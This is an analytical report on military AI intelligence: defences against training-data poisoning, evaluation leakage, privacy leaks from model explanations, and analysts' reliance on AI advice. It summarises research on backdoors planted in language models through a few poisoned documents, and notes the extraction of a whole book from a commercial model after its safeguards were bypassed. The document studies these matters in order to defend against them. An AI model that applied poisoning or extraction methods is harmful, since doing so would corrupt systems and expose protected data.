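Deception through live inputs is different, because armies used decoys long before they used AI. False ship positions are also on public record. In June 2021, H. I. Sutton reported for USNI News that tracking data showed a British and a Dutch warship approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed both in port in Odesa. No poisoned model was involved, and Sutton did not report that the false data fooled any targeting software. But a fusion model that received the tracking data without the webcam footage would have placed the ships in the wrong part of the Black Sea, and an explanation would have correctly identified the tracking data as the reason.

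### Defences and their limits

In May 2025, US agencies and their partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK published *AI Data Security* (NSA, 2025), joint guidance on the data used to train and operate AI systems. The announcement from the US civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), encourages defence contractors and owners of national security systems to review the guidance.

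Much of the advice concerns signed data. An organisation should keep a ledger that lets people add entries but not change old ones. Whoever revises an item signs the revision. Software checks the database's certificate before each training run and stops the run if the check fails. In the orange diamond example, these measures would catch someone who altered images or labels after they arrived, but not a contractor who supplied false images from the start and signed every one.

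Signing works less well for data from the web. Many large image collections are lists of web addresses, and whoever takes over an address can change what it points to after the curator has checked it. NSA estimates that an attacker could often gain enough control of such a collection to poison it for roughly $1,000. It recommends that the curator publish a hash of every item so that users can discard whatever has changed. Pages that software has crawled directly have no checked original to compare with, and the guidance advises organisations that cannot vet web-crawled data not to use it for now. It also recommends that organisations using another developer's model ask for certification that the training data contained no known compromised material, though this does not cover poison that nobody has found.

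Anomaly screening looks for items that differ statistically from the rest. It might well find 250 documents full of gibberish, but it is less likely to find a plausible article, and NSA concedes that edits which look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against. Screening can also remove useful data. If a detector is trained mostly on images of desert sites, screening might delete the few images of forest sites that it needs.

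For systems already in use, the guidance suggests that gradual changes in inputs or performance more likely indicate ordinary drift, while abrupt changes more likely indicate an attack. This rule is doubtful in wartime, because the start of a war abruptly changes sensor data and a patient adversary can introduce false data slowly.

NSA also recommends adding clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples when there are few of them. Souly and colleagues' results partly contradict this, because 250 poisoned documents still created a backdoor despite extra clean text. They also found that later training on clean data can weaken a backdoor, which gives the advice some support, but they do not know how much training would be enough.

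Some developers filter out suspected propaganda instead. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes doing this for an open language model. The filtering is partly by topic, because Russian law suppresses dissent on some subjects and makes the remaining text one-sided. But a model that has seen little Russian propaganda may be worse at recognising it, and intelligence analysts sometimes need to know what the Kremlin is claiming. Filtering at the retrieval stage has also had limited success. When GDI blocked 191 sites from Claude's searches, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to 1. However, 10 answers agreed with the false claim in one condition and 13 in the other, too few to show any effect. The claims may already have spread to sites that were not on the list.

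Independent sources are the most useful defence against decoys and false signals, as the webcams in Odesa showed. For web data, NSA gives the example of trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, but this fails if one operation runs many sites. NSA also recommends combining several models so that the others outvote a poisoned one, which works only if the models were trained on different data. An analyst who checks one chatbot's claim with another may get an answer based on the same planted article.

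The last defence is to test the model on data the adversary could not have tampered with. NSA recommends training and evaluation sets that don't overlap, but randomly splitting a poisoned collection puts poisoned data in both. An agency needs a test set from a separate source, such as buildings its own people have inspected, and should hide that set from suppliers.

Even this test can miss a planted marking. Suppose the agency has 500 inspected buildings, of which 50 are missile stores. About five will have an orange diamond, and four or five of those will be ordinary buildings that the detector wrongly flags. These mistakes raise the detector's error rate by only about one percentage point. Engineers who looked at the heat maps for them would see the same diamond in each. But if the adversary chose a marking that no ordinary building has, the test set would contain no example of it, and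 the engineers would have to find the planted images in the training data.

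## What leaking data does to the trace

"Leakage" has two meanings in machine learning. Evaluation leakage occurs when a model gets information in training that it should not have during a test, which inflates its score. An analyst who relies on that score can then call a judgment "probable" on the basis of a false accuracy figure. Disclosure leakage occurs when someone can recover sensitive training or input data from a model, its outputs or its explanations. This risk gives an agency a reason to withhold the trace from people who need it.

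### How the answers get into the training data

If a satellite photographs the same warehouse every month and a developer splits the pictures at random, the June picture may land in the training set and the July picture in the test set. The detector can then classify the July picture correctly by recognising the warehouse, even if it has learned nothing general about missile stores. Neighbouring tiles cut from one large image cause the same problem because they share soil, shadows and haze. *Forward-Facing Near-Infrared Adds Little to Colour for Farm-Machinery Traversability* (2026) notes that a random test point in geographic data often has a near-duplicate in the training set.

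Information recorded after an event can also reveal the event to a model. Suppose an agency tests a model on last year's records to see whether it can predict which missile units will leave their bases. If staff marked a unit as "relocated" in the site database after it left, the model's input already contains the answer. To catch this, the developer has to know when someone last changed each field. Language models have the same problem with past events, because their training text may include news written afterwards. An evaluator can avoid this by testing only on events that took place after the training data ends, but there may be few of them.

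Sometimes an input stands in for the label. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) describes a model that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. A site database could contain a similar field, such as "assigned missile brigade", which staff fill in only after deciding that a building is a missile store.

A leaked 2012 NSA presentation, published by The Intercept as *SKYNET* (2015), contains a possible case of data leakage in real intelligence work. It describes software that searched about 55 million phone identities in Pakistan for al-Qaeda couriers. The NSA had only seven known courier phones. It held out each one in turn and trained the model on the rest, with 100,000 random phones as examples of non-couriers. At a threshold that missed half of the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18%. To get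 more examples, staff searched old reports for the word "courier" and kept the phones with "interesting" travel patterns. The false-alarm rate then fell to 0.008%.

But the software also measured travel, so the extra examples may have taught it the staff's idea of how a courier travels. This is an inference, and the slides do not show that it inflated the score. The NSA was encouraged that it was already monitoring 21 of the 500 highest-scoring phones. That overlap means little if analysts had also chosen those phones for their travel patterns. The highest-scoring phone among those that had been to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to an employee of the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and a reporter may well travel like a courier.

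Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, criticised the test on other grounds. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) quotes him as saying that the results would be worthless if the NSA had tested on its training records. The slides indicate that it had not. SC Magazine reports that he also called the training data insufficient and unrepresentative. This objection is hard to rebut because there were only seven phones.

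### A random split and a split by region

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer has ten pictures each of 100 missile stores and 100 other buildings, spread across ten regions. The developer trains a detector on 1,600 of the pictures, chosen at random, and tests it on the other 400. For any test picture, the chance that none of the other nine pictures of the same building is in the training set is about one in two million, so practically every test building also appears in the training set. The developer then trains a second detector on pictures from eight regions and tests it on pictures from the other two.

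| | Random split | Split by region |
|---|---|---|
| Missile stores flagged | 96% | 80% |
| Other buildings flagged | 4% | 16% |
| Accuracy on the test set | 96% | 82% |
| Probability that a flag is right, if one building in ten is a missile store | 73% | 36% |
| US term | likely | unlikely |

If a supplier reports only the results from the random split, the judgment shifts by two likelihood terms. As with the orange diamond, calibrating on the random test set would not reveal the error.

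Real studies show the same danger. *Forest tree species classification and entropy-derived uncertainty mapping using extreme gradient boosting* (2025) reports an F1 score of 0.93 from a random split of satellite data. (F1 combines missed and false detections, and 1 is perfect.) The paper rejects that figure as too optimistic because pixels from the same plot of forest could fall on both sides of the split, so it divides the area into blocks 60 metres wide. *Ten Architectures, One Error* (2026) points out that blocks alone may not be enough, because two samples on either side of a boundary are still neighbours. A developer can leave an unused strip between the blocks.

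The split can also change which model looks best. *CITYREP* (2026), a benchmark for models of urban areas, found that random splits often raised models' apparent performance and changed their ranking. An agency that compares two suppliers' detectors on a random split could therefore buy the worse one.

There are good arguments against always using the lower figure. *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image-label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley* (2026) cites research arguing that spatial splits are unsuitable for judging a map's accuracy and may be too pessimistic when the samples are properly drawn at random from the mapped area. The paper reports both results and treats them as bounds. For Building 14, the split by region is the better guide if the detector has not trained on that area.

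The random split does not test whether the detector responds to change, even in areas it was trained on. A detector that has memorised a building as a missile store may keep giving it a high score after the missiles are gone. To test for this, the developer needs later pictures of buildings whose use has changed.

Both tests depend on provenance. If a reseller has removed the coordinates and dates, the developer cannot reliably separate the pictures by region or by time. Comparing hashes finds only exact copies, so it misses overlapping tiles.

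### How common evaluation leakage is

Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews in which researchers had found errors in their own fields' use of machine learning. Their 2022 version counted 329 affected papers in 17 fields, and every review had found leakage. The published version, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, revised the number of papers to 294. By May 2024 their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 papers in 30 fields. These counts do not give the rate of leakage in science as a whole, because Kapoor and Narayanan looked for reviews that reported errors. The list is still worrying for satellite work, because its one review of satellite imaging found that all 17 papers examined had used training and test sets that were not independent.

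Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined research on predicting civil wars, which is closer to intelligence analysis. Four papers had claimed that complex models did much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method, but all four had leakage. One had achieved near-perfect accuracy with variables that were stand-ins for civil war itself. Once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the errors, the complex models were not substantially better than logistic regression.

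Nobody could have found these errors by reading the papers, and a military customer who receives only a supplier's test report could not find such errors either. Kapoor and Narayanan propose a "model info sheet" in which the developer must argue that each known type of leakage is absent. They concede that a developer can still make false claims on the sheet, and that checking those claims requires rerunning the analysis with the original code and data.

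Language models make the problem harder because they learn from so much public text. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) audits a widely used set of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For certain problems, each of the three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the problem statement. Because GPT-5 had the answers, OpenAI had another model check that it had not given too much away. The company concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the problems in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the set.

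The audit found a second fault that lowers scores. Of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models did not solve consistently, 59.4% had faulty tests or descriptions, and many of the tests rejected correct solutions. The auditors deliberately chose difficult problems, and the faulty ones make up about 16% of the full set. The research group Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken.

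An agency can write private test questions about its own subjects. But if it runs them on a supplier's remote service that keeps the text for training, the next model may be trained on them, and the agency also reveals its interests to the supplier.

### When an explanation exposes the shortcut

Feature attribution exposes leakage when a person can tell that the model should not have used the feature. If most of the credit for predicting a unit's departure goes to the field "relocated", an analyst will ask when someone filled it in. Written reasoning can also expose leakage. In one problem from the OpenAI audit, GPT-5.2's reasoning referred to an option that the hidden tests required but the problem statement did not ask for. The reasoning also gave the approximate software release that introduced the option, which suggested that the model had been exposed to the release notes.

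When a shortcut is plausible, the explanation can make it look like evidence. The farm-machinery study describes research in which location dominated the list of important variables in a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. When the researchers chose variables by testing on separate areas, they dropped the location variables because they made predictions worse. An analyst who saw only the first list could easily have invented a reason why location mattered. For instance, if an explanation attributes most of a fusion model's prediction to "distance from the provincial capital", the analyst may think of supply roads, although the model has only learned which province its known missile stores were in.

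Duplicates are harder still to spot in a heat map. A detector that recognises a particular warehouse from its training data may respond to the roof and loading door, the same features an expert would look for. The map can also pass a faithfulness test, because hiding the roof does lower the detector's score.

The developer can learn more by splitting the data by region and repeating the attribution. If a feature loses its importance when the model is tested on a new region, the first explanation described a shortcut. This check requires retraining the model, so a customer usually has to ask the supplier to do it.

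### What a model discloses about its training data

A model has memorised a text if it can reproduce long passages of it. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models and in some cases recovered whole books almost word for word. They recovered one book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a score of 95.8% after bypassing the model's safeguards. A secret report is probably harder to recover than a well-known book, because the training text may contain many copies of the book but only one of the report. But an adversary may need only one sentence of the report, such as the one that names an informant.

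Through membership inference, an outsider may also be able to tell that a record was in the training set without recovering its contents. This works because models tend to fit the examples they trained on better than new ones. For an intelligence agency, a record's presence in the training set can be secret. If an adversary learns that a detector was trained on pictures of one of its depots, it knows the depot has been noticed and can move what is inside.

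Explanations can make this inference easier. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) found that gradient-based explanations reveal a significant amount about which examples were in the training set. Methods based on changing the input and measuring the effect on the output revealed less. The paper attributes this to those methods' use of unnatural inputs, which can also make the explanations less accurate.

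More recently, *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and found that the usual settings leaked up to 74.9% more membership information than earlier work had measured. Measures such as adding noise to the explanation or capping its largest values reduced the leak by 46.5 to 95%. On average the explanations lost at most 3.3% of their usefulness by the study's own measure. The tests used public sets of small images, such as traffic signs, so the figures may not hold for military imagery.

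Training-data attribution is the most revealing kind of explanation because some versions show the user the influential training examples. Shokri and colleagues could rebuild almost an entire training set from such explanations when the data had many features per example. Unusual examples were especially exposed because they influence the model more. In an intelligence dataset, the unusual example might be the only photograph taken from inside a facility. An engineer tracing an error in the detector needs training-data attribution, but an agency would be unwise to offer it to every user.

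These attacks require access to the system, so on a closed military network the attacker would probably be an insider, an allied user or someone with a captured computer. For many agencies, the more immediate problem may be that authorised users see material they have no need to know.

### Explanations and source links that reveal sources

A trace can reveal a source even if nobody attacks the model. *Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) reviews 57 studies and warns that the content of an explanation may expose confidential information.

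In the earlier fusion example, radio emissions received a Shapley value of 0.25. Anyone who reads that number learns that the agency can detect the missile unit's radios. If the enemy finds this out, the unit can stop transmitting. A link to an informant's report may reveal the report's date, its place and the few people who could have known its contents, even to a reader who doesn't have permission to open it.

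Source information also appears on the page. The NSA slides are marked "TOP SECRET//COMINT//REL TO USA, FVEY". "COMINT" stands for communications intelligence, which is the type of source, and "REL TO USA, FVEY" limits the readers to the United States and its four partners in the Five Eyes alliance.

The more of the trace a report includes, the fewer people are therefore allowed to read it. Suppose the case for Building 14 consists of a satellite image and a statement from an informant whose only source was that image. The table gives three invented versions of the report.

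| Version | Evidence shown | Readers | What a reader can work out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full trace | "Satellite image, and a clerk in the governor's office who saw that image at a briefing" | 12 | One source, so 36% |
| Source descriptions | "Satellite image, and a human source with good access" | 400 | Apparently two sources, so 74% |
| Judgment only | "Building 14 is unlikely (20–45%) to be a missile store" | 5,000 | Nothing beyond the stated range |

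The 400 readers in the middle are in some ways worse off than the 5,000, because they have enough information to challenge the official judgment but not enough to see why it is right. The many reports from Curveball made the same mistake easy to make.

### What the remedies cost the commander

A source descriptor can repair much of this if it covers independence as well as quality. "The human source relied on the satellite image" would have corrected the 74% without identifying the clerk, if enough other people had seen the image. The commander still has to trust whoever wrote the description, because reading it won't reveal whether the clerk's access was poor or the description is out of date.

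With layered access, everyone receives the same report, but each reader can open only the layers their clearance allows. The commander can start with the judgment and ask for more, but someone has to decide whether to grant the request, and in a fast operation the answer may come after the strike. A locked layer also shows that secret evidence exists, so the agency may have to put one in every report to hide which reports rely on such evidence.

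An agency can also restrict which documents its models can read. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) describes how this works for language models. The commercial model stays the same, but each user's questions go to a secure library that holds only the documents that user may see. An analyst working on Iraq could not get reports from agents in China because their library would not contain them. Several of the people quoted in the article sell such systems, so their claims need independent testing. The basic idea is sound, though, because a model cannot quote a document it has never received.

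The drawback is that two users can get different answers to the same question. A commander whose library lacks the second, independent report on a building would see 36% where headquarters sees 74%. Neither model has made an error, and the commander may not know that a fuller answer exists. German also reports that secure systems often delete questions and answers at the end of a session. This protects secrets but destroys the record an investigator would need to trace a claim like the one about the Chinese ship.

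Separation becomes harder if models are trained on secrets. In March 2026 the Pentagon was discussing plans to train military versions of commercial models in accredited data centres, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. Until then, the models could read classified documents but not be trained on them. A system can withhold a document from a user, but nobody can reliably block access to a single fact stored in a model's weights. In German's article, former CIA analyst Emily Harding calls this "kind of a Catch-22", because a model given enough information to be useful also holds too much.

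The safest option is to train a separate model for each classification level, using only material that all its users may see. The agency then has to test and calibrate each model separately. The commander's model has probably learned from less data, and someone must review any answer from a more highly classified model before the commander can see it.

Each change of supplier adds to this work. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that seven companies agreed in May to deploy models on the Pentagon's classified networks. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that by September the Pentagon was poised to move all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October.

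Cleared reviewers can read the whole trace on behalf of people who aren't allowed to. A reviewer could check whether the sources are independent, whether the supplier tested the detector on a separate region, and whether the likelihood term fits the evidence, then tell the commander only the result. This is probably the best protection for a decision to strike, but it is slow. At ten minutes each, one reviewer would need more than 97 hours to check the 585 flags from the province in the earlier example, so the agency would have to reserve the full review for buildings that someone proposes to attack. The commander also can't catch anything the reviewer misses, because the evidence is in the part of the trace that the commander isn't allowed to read.

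## What analysts and commanders do with explanations

A commander who can read the whole trace may still make a bad decision. A persuasive explanation can lead someone to accept a wrong alert, and even a good explanation doesn't help someone who has no time to read it. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use AI advice, but few included soldiers or intelligence analysts.

### Too much reliance and too little

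Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to act on wrong advice, for instance by approving a strike on a misidentified building, or to overlook a missile store because the detector raised no alert. The opposite error, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice despite evidence that it is better than one's own judgment.

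Even after a disaster, people can disagree about whether the operators trusted a system too much or too little. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser with the Aegis combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, attributes this partly to overconfidence in the system. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the same case as an example of aversion, because in their account Aegis was right and the crew rejected its output. The US Navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data showed the airliner climbing while members of the crew reported it descending. This fits the second account better, although "rejected" suggests a deliberate choice that the crew, under such stress, may never have made. A display that made the climb obvious might have helped them,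 whereas an explanation of how Aegis worked would hardly have helped.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied reliance on AI with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their shape and did five practice rounds. They then identified ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they saw a second identification, said to come from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The second identification was right or wrong at random.

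People with a middling background in AI relied on it most. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after advice from the AI was 20% for those with the least background, peaked at 25% for those in the middle, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a little knowledge making people overconfident. But changing an answer is only a mistake if the first answer was right. Participants got an average of 2.65 of the 5 practice rounds right, barely better than guessing. Many therefore had good reason to doubt their own answers, which makes the results weaker evidence of who relied on the AI too much than of who relied on it at all.

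Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. On the easier aircraft, they estimate that cadets followed wrong advice from the AI 8.3% of the time and the comparison group 18.2%. This is encouraging for armies, but the reason for the difference is unclear. The estimate adjusts for the cadets being much better at the task (77% right in practice, against 52%), but they also took the test three years later, after chatbots had become common. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training helped, but accept that they cannot prove it.

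The paper's result on aversion is doubtful. It reports that cadets rejected correct advice from the AI in 44.4% of the easier trials and the public in 45.1%, and concludes that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The paper says it counted only trials in which the advice contradicted the first answer. Yet its total of 516 trials for the cadets is close to the 524 expected if it had counted every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). About half of that advice was correct, so 44.4% of all trials would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Many of these "rejections" were probably cadets who had already given the right answer and kept it.

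Half of the advisers were described as having "undergone extensive testing and training", and the others as "still undergoing testing". Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds with the first description and 4.6% with the second, while it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an AI. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the advice was right or wrong at random under both descriptions, so the description was no guide to accuracy. A supplier's unsupported claim of thorough testing could influence officers in the same way.

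### Whether explanations improve decisions

Unlike these two studies, *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gave participants explanations. Online workers judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, and answered logic questions from a law school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. They did better when they saw the AI's answer and its confidence than when they worked alone. Adding an explanation did not improve their results further, but it made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether or not it was right. *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable AI in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) pooled earlier experiments and also found no significant benefit from explanations over the AI's prediction alone.

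Greater trust can even look like better decisions. In this invented example, an analyst gets 100 alerts, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | No explanation | Persuasive explanation | Explanation that helps the analyst check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right alerts accepted | 60 | 76 | 70 |
| Wrong alerts accepted | 8 | 18 | 4 |
| Correct decisions | 72 | 78 | 86 |

The persuasive explanation raises the number of correct decisions from 72 to 78, which a supplier could advertise, but it also more than doubles the number of wrong alerts that the analyst accepts. This may be acceptable if accepting an alert means sending a drone for a closer look, but if it means a strike, the analyst is better off without the explanation. Experiments should therefore report how often analysts accept wrong alerts separately from how often they reject correct ones.

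In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) found conditions in which explanations do help. Across five experiments, 731 people tried to solve mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations that made the AI's answer easier to check reduced overreliance when the maze was hard, but made little difference when it was easy, presumably because people could then check the answer without them. For Building 14, a heat map on a blurred image saves an analyst little work, because someone still has to find out what the building is. A link to last week's image with the loading door marked would save the analyst more work.

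People don't necessarily like the designs that help them most. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos had 199 people choose lower-carbohydrate replacements for ingredients in pictured meals. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These obstacles reduced overreliance on the AI compared with the simple explanations, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An army that chooses software by asking analysts which version they prefer could therefore choose the one that misleads them. CREST notes that users find saliency maps (heat maps) intuitive to interpret, but this is equally weak evidence that the maps help.

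Experiments with language models give similar results. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 people answered questions with the help of a model's responses. Explanations made participants rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. They relied less on incorrect answers when the response included sources or when the explanation contradicted itself. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) asked people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy, and longer explanations raised their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate.

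Most of these participants were members of the public doing low-stakes tasks, so trained analysts might do better. But the analysts' task is harder, because they may never learn what was in the building, while anyone can eventually find the exit to a maze. Until someone tests explanations with analysts working on realistic intelligence, an agency has no good reason to assume that adding explanations will reduce errors.

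### An answer to the analyst's own question

One reason explanations fail may be that they answer a question the analyst did not ask. Britain's security and intelligence agencies partly funded the 2021 research of Baber and colleagues on this problem. Its summary, CREST's *Understanding the Problem of Explanation When Using AI in Intelligence Analysis*, defines explanation as the process by which two parties establish common ground. They have to agree on which features of a situation matter and why. The report distinguishes three levels of relevance, which for Building 14 could be:

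- **Cluster:** a blast wall, a wide loading door and tracks from heavy vehicles often occur together.
- **Belief:** they occur together because a missile unit needs protection from explosions and room to move its launchers.
- **Policy:** the belief justifies sending a drone to look, and would justify a strike only if the drone confirmed it.

A heat map covers part of the first level. It can show that the detector responded to the wall and the door, but not why they would occur together at a missile store or what to do. An image specialist might need only the cluster, while a commander is more likely to ask about the policy. CREST therefore recommends that explanations suit their audience, allow the user to take part, and help the user act where necessary.

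CREST's *Why AI Systems Need to Explain Themselves* reduces the user's question to "why are you telling me that?" It argues that an explanation should be a conversation about possible answers and their consequences, rather than an account of how the algorithm produced one answer. The article compares this to the way an experienced doctor weighs several diagnoses and asks the patient questions that help distinguish them. For Building 14, useful questions might be "What would I expect to see if this were a food warehouse?" and "Which single observation would change the assessment most?"

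This theory is sensible but only partly tested. CREST offers a framework but does not show that analysts who get such explanations make fewer errors. *An analysis of expertise in intelligence analysis* (2021) draws on interviews with six defence intelligence analysts of similar seniority, using a method that draws out how experts make decisions. Six interviews can help a designer understand the work, but they cannot establish which explanations improve it. A language model's stated reasons may also not reflect how it reached its answer, so the analyst should be able to trace each reply to a document or image.

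CREST also reports a numerical rule. Based on a model of human decision-making, its researchers proposed that a person with no other sources should accept an AI system's recommendation only when the system's confidence is above 94%. An analyst should not apply that figure to every alert. In a simple choice between accepting a recommendation and doing nothing, accepting is worthwhile when:

p > C / (B + C)

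Here p is the probability that the recommendation is right, B is the benefit of accepting a right one, and C is the harm from accepting a wrong one. A threshold of 94% is correct if the harm is about 16 times the benefit. The threshold could be far lower for sending a drone and higher for bombing a building in a town. The rule also works only if p is calibrated.

### Minutes per target

All this takes time. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) cites Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, who said the Maven Smart System could process around 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models and 5,000 afterwards. Manson also described an army artillery targeter who began as a sceptic but came to trust the system. He ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" as potential targets appeared, with little idea why the software had flagged them.

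One person's experience cannot show how common this is, and it is unclear from the account whether any of the targets he accepted were wrong. But his experience fits an earlier review, cited by Kahn and colleagues, which found that people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. If Maven had been right nearly every time the targeter checked, his growing trust would have been reasonable, but it would also have made him less likely to notice an error.

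According to Kahn and colleagues, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. If 20 reviewers each spent eight hours a day only checking targets, they would have a total of 9,600 minutes each day to divide among all the targets.

| Targets per day | Minutes per target for 20 reviewers | Reviewers needed for 10-minute checks | Reviewers needed for 30-minute checks |
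|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.6 | 21 | 63 |
| 5,000 | 1.9 | 105 | 313 |

In 1.9 minutes, a reviewer can read the alert, look at one image and note its date. In 30 minutes, they might also compare that image with older ones, open the source reports, check whether any of them copies another, and search for the place online. At Minab, that search would have turned up the school's website. These times are assumptions, and some checks take much longer because the reviewer must wait for a new satellite image or an answer from another office.

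The low share of wrong targets makes reviewing harder. If 99% of the 5,000 targets are right, 50 are wrong. Each of the 20 reviewers would see 250 targets a day, of which two or three would be wrong on average. A reviewer who accepted every target would be right 99% of the time but would catch no errors.

The system can process 5,000 targets a day, but US forces would not strike that many. If commanders proposed to attack one in 20, the same team would have 250 targets to check and 38 minutes for each. Staff can also check fixed sites before a war starts, provided that someone checks them again before the strike. These figures support limiting the number of targets sent for approval to the number that people can check. The lack of time for checks becomes a serious problem if commanders raise the number of strikes to match what the software can process.

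*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses raised this concern in Washington on 16 September 2026, at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told members that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene in time, and cited Ukraine, where AI has cut the time taken for some decisions from hours to minutes. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA warned that such speed makes it difficult to determine whether a person really exercised judgment before a strike.

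Their testimony is expert opinion, and Oliverio reports no measurements of how long reviewers spend. An army could easily collect these by having its software log when a target appeared, which evidence the reviewer opened and when the reviewer approved the target. An approval after four seconds with no image opened would be strong evidence that nobody checked. A longer time is weaker evidence that someone did, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

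### Should armies require explainability?

Some lawyers, officials and campaigners want armies to use only AI whose outputs they can explain. Wood notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross and the US Defense Department both name explainability as a factor in the responsible use of AI and autonomous weapons.

The legal argument for explanations starts from a commander's duties. Under the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. A commander who sees only a score of "0.83" has nothing to verify and no way to recognise a reason for doubt. The argument from responsibility is that, after a mistaken strike, an investigator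 has to judge whether the commander's belief was reasonable at the time, which is difficult if the commander's only reason was that the software recommended the target.

These arguments justify requiring reasons, but the duty concerns the target, so the reasons need not describe the model. A commander could verify Building 14 with a current image and an independent report, even if nobody can explain the detector that first flagged it. A heat map showing exactly which parts of a three-year-old image influenced the detector would not be enough, because the image may be out of date. The law therefore supports requiring evidence and sources much more clearly than it supports requiring explainable algorithms.

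Wood argues that explanations help the engineers who design and repair a system far more than the soldiers who use it. Many autonomous weapons contain no AI. A missile that homes in on radar signals, for example, follows a simple rule, and its operator needs to know when that rule will fail. When a weapon operates without human supervision, nobody is there to read an explanation. If a person does supervise it, an explanation short enough to read in combat may omit the factor that caused the error.

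Wood recommends that each system have a trained handler who knows it well, as a military dog does. A dog's handler can often predict what it will do without being able to see its reasons. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, but doubts that a written guide to them would help a stranger much. He also warns that explainability could become a "check box" that persuades an army to give systems to poorly trained users or to move users between systems without retraining them. He accepts that explainable AI could add something to a well-trained team.

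The comparison with a dog is weaker for intelligence software. A handler sees within seconds whether the dog has found something, and learns from thousands of such searches. An analyst may wait years to find out what was in a building, or never find out, so long experience with a detector can make the analyst more confident but no better at judging its errors. A supplier can also replace the model overnight, so that some of the analyst's experience is with a different system. Finally, a dog searches one place at a time, while a detector can repeat an error across a whole province before anyone notices.

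Reliability in testing has limits too, because the theatre may differ from the test data. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, give the example of a model that learned to recognise flooded buildings in images of Houston, which might not work well in Germany or Russia. They are especially concerned about language models advertised as all-purpose assistants, because users will try them on tasks that nobody has tested. Even in familiar conditions, a reliability figure describes many cases, so a commander who knows that 99% of nominations are correct still cannot tell whether a particular one is wrong.

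Wood could reply that an explanation may not reveal this either, and the experiments give him some support, since explanations often led people to accept wrong answers. But the experiments also support giving people sources and making checks easier, and training in a system's general behaviour cannot replace either. At the Washington hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer and scholar of military ethics, asked for parts of both approaches. He wanted more AI education for the military, including specialised training for targeting staff, and urged policymakers to consider how a system fails in a particular environment and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

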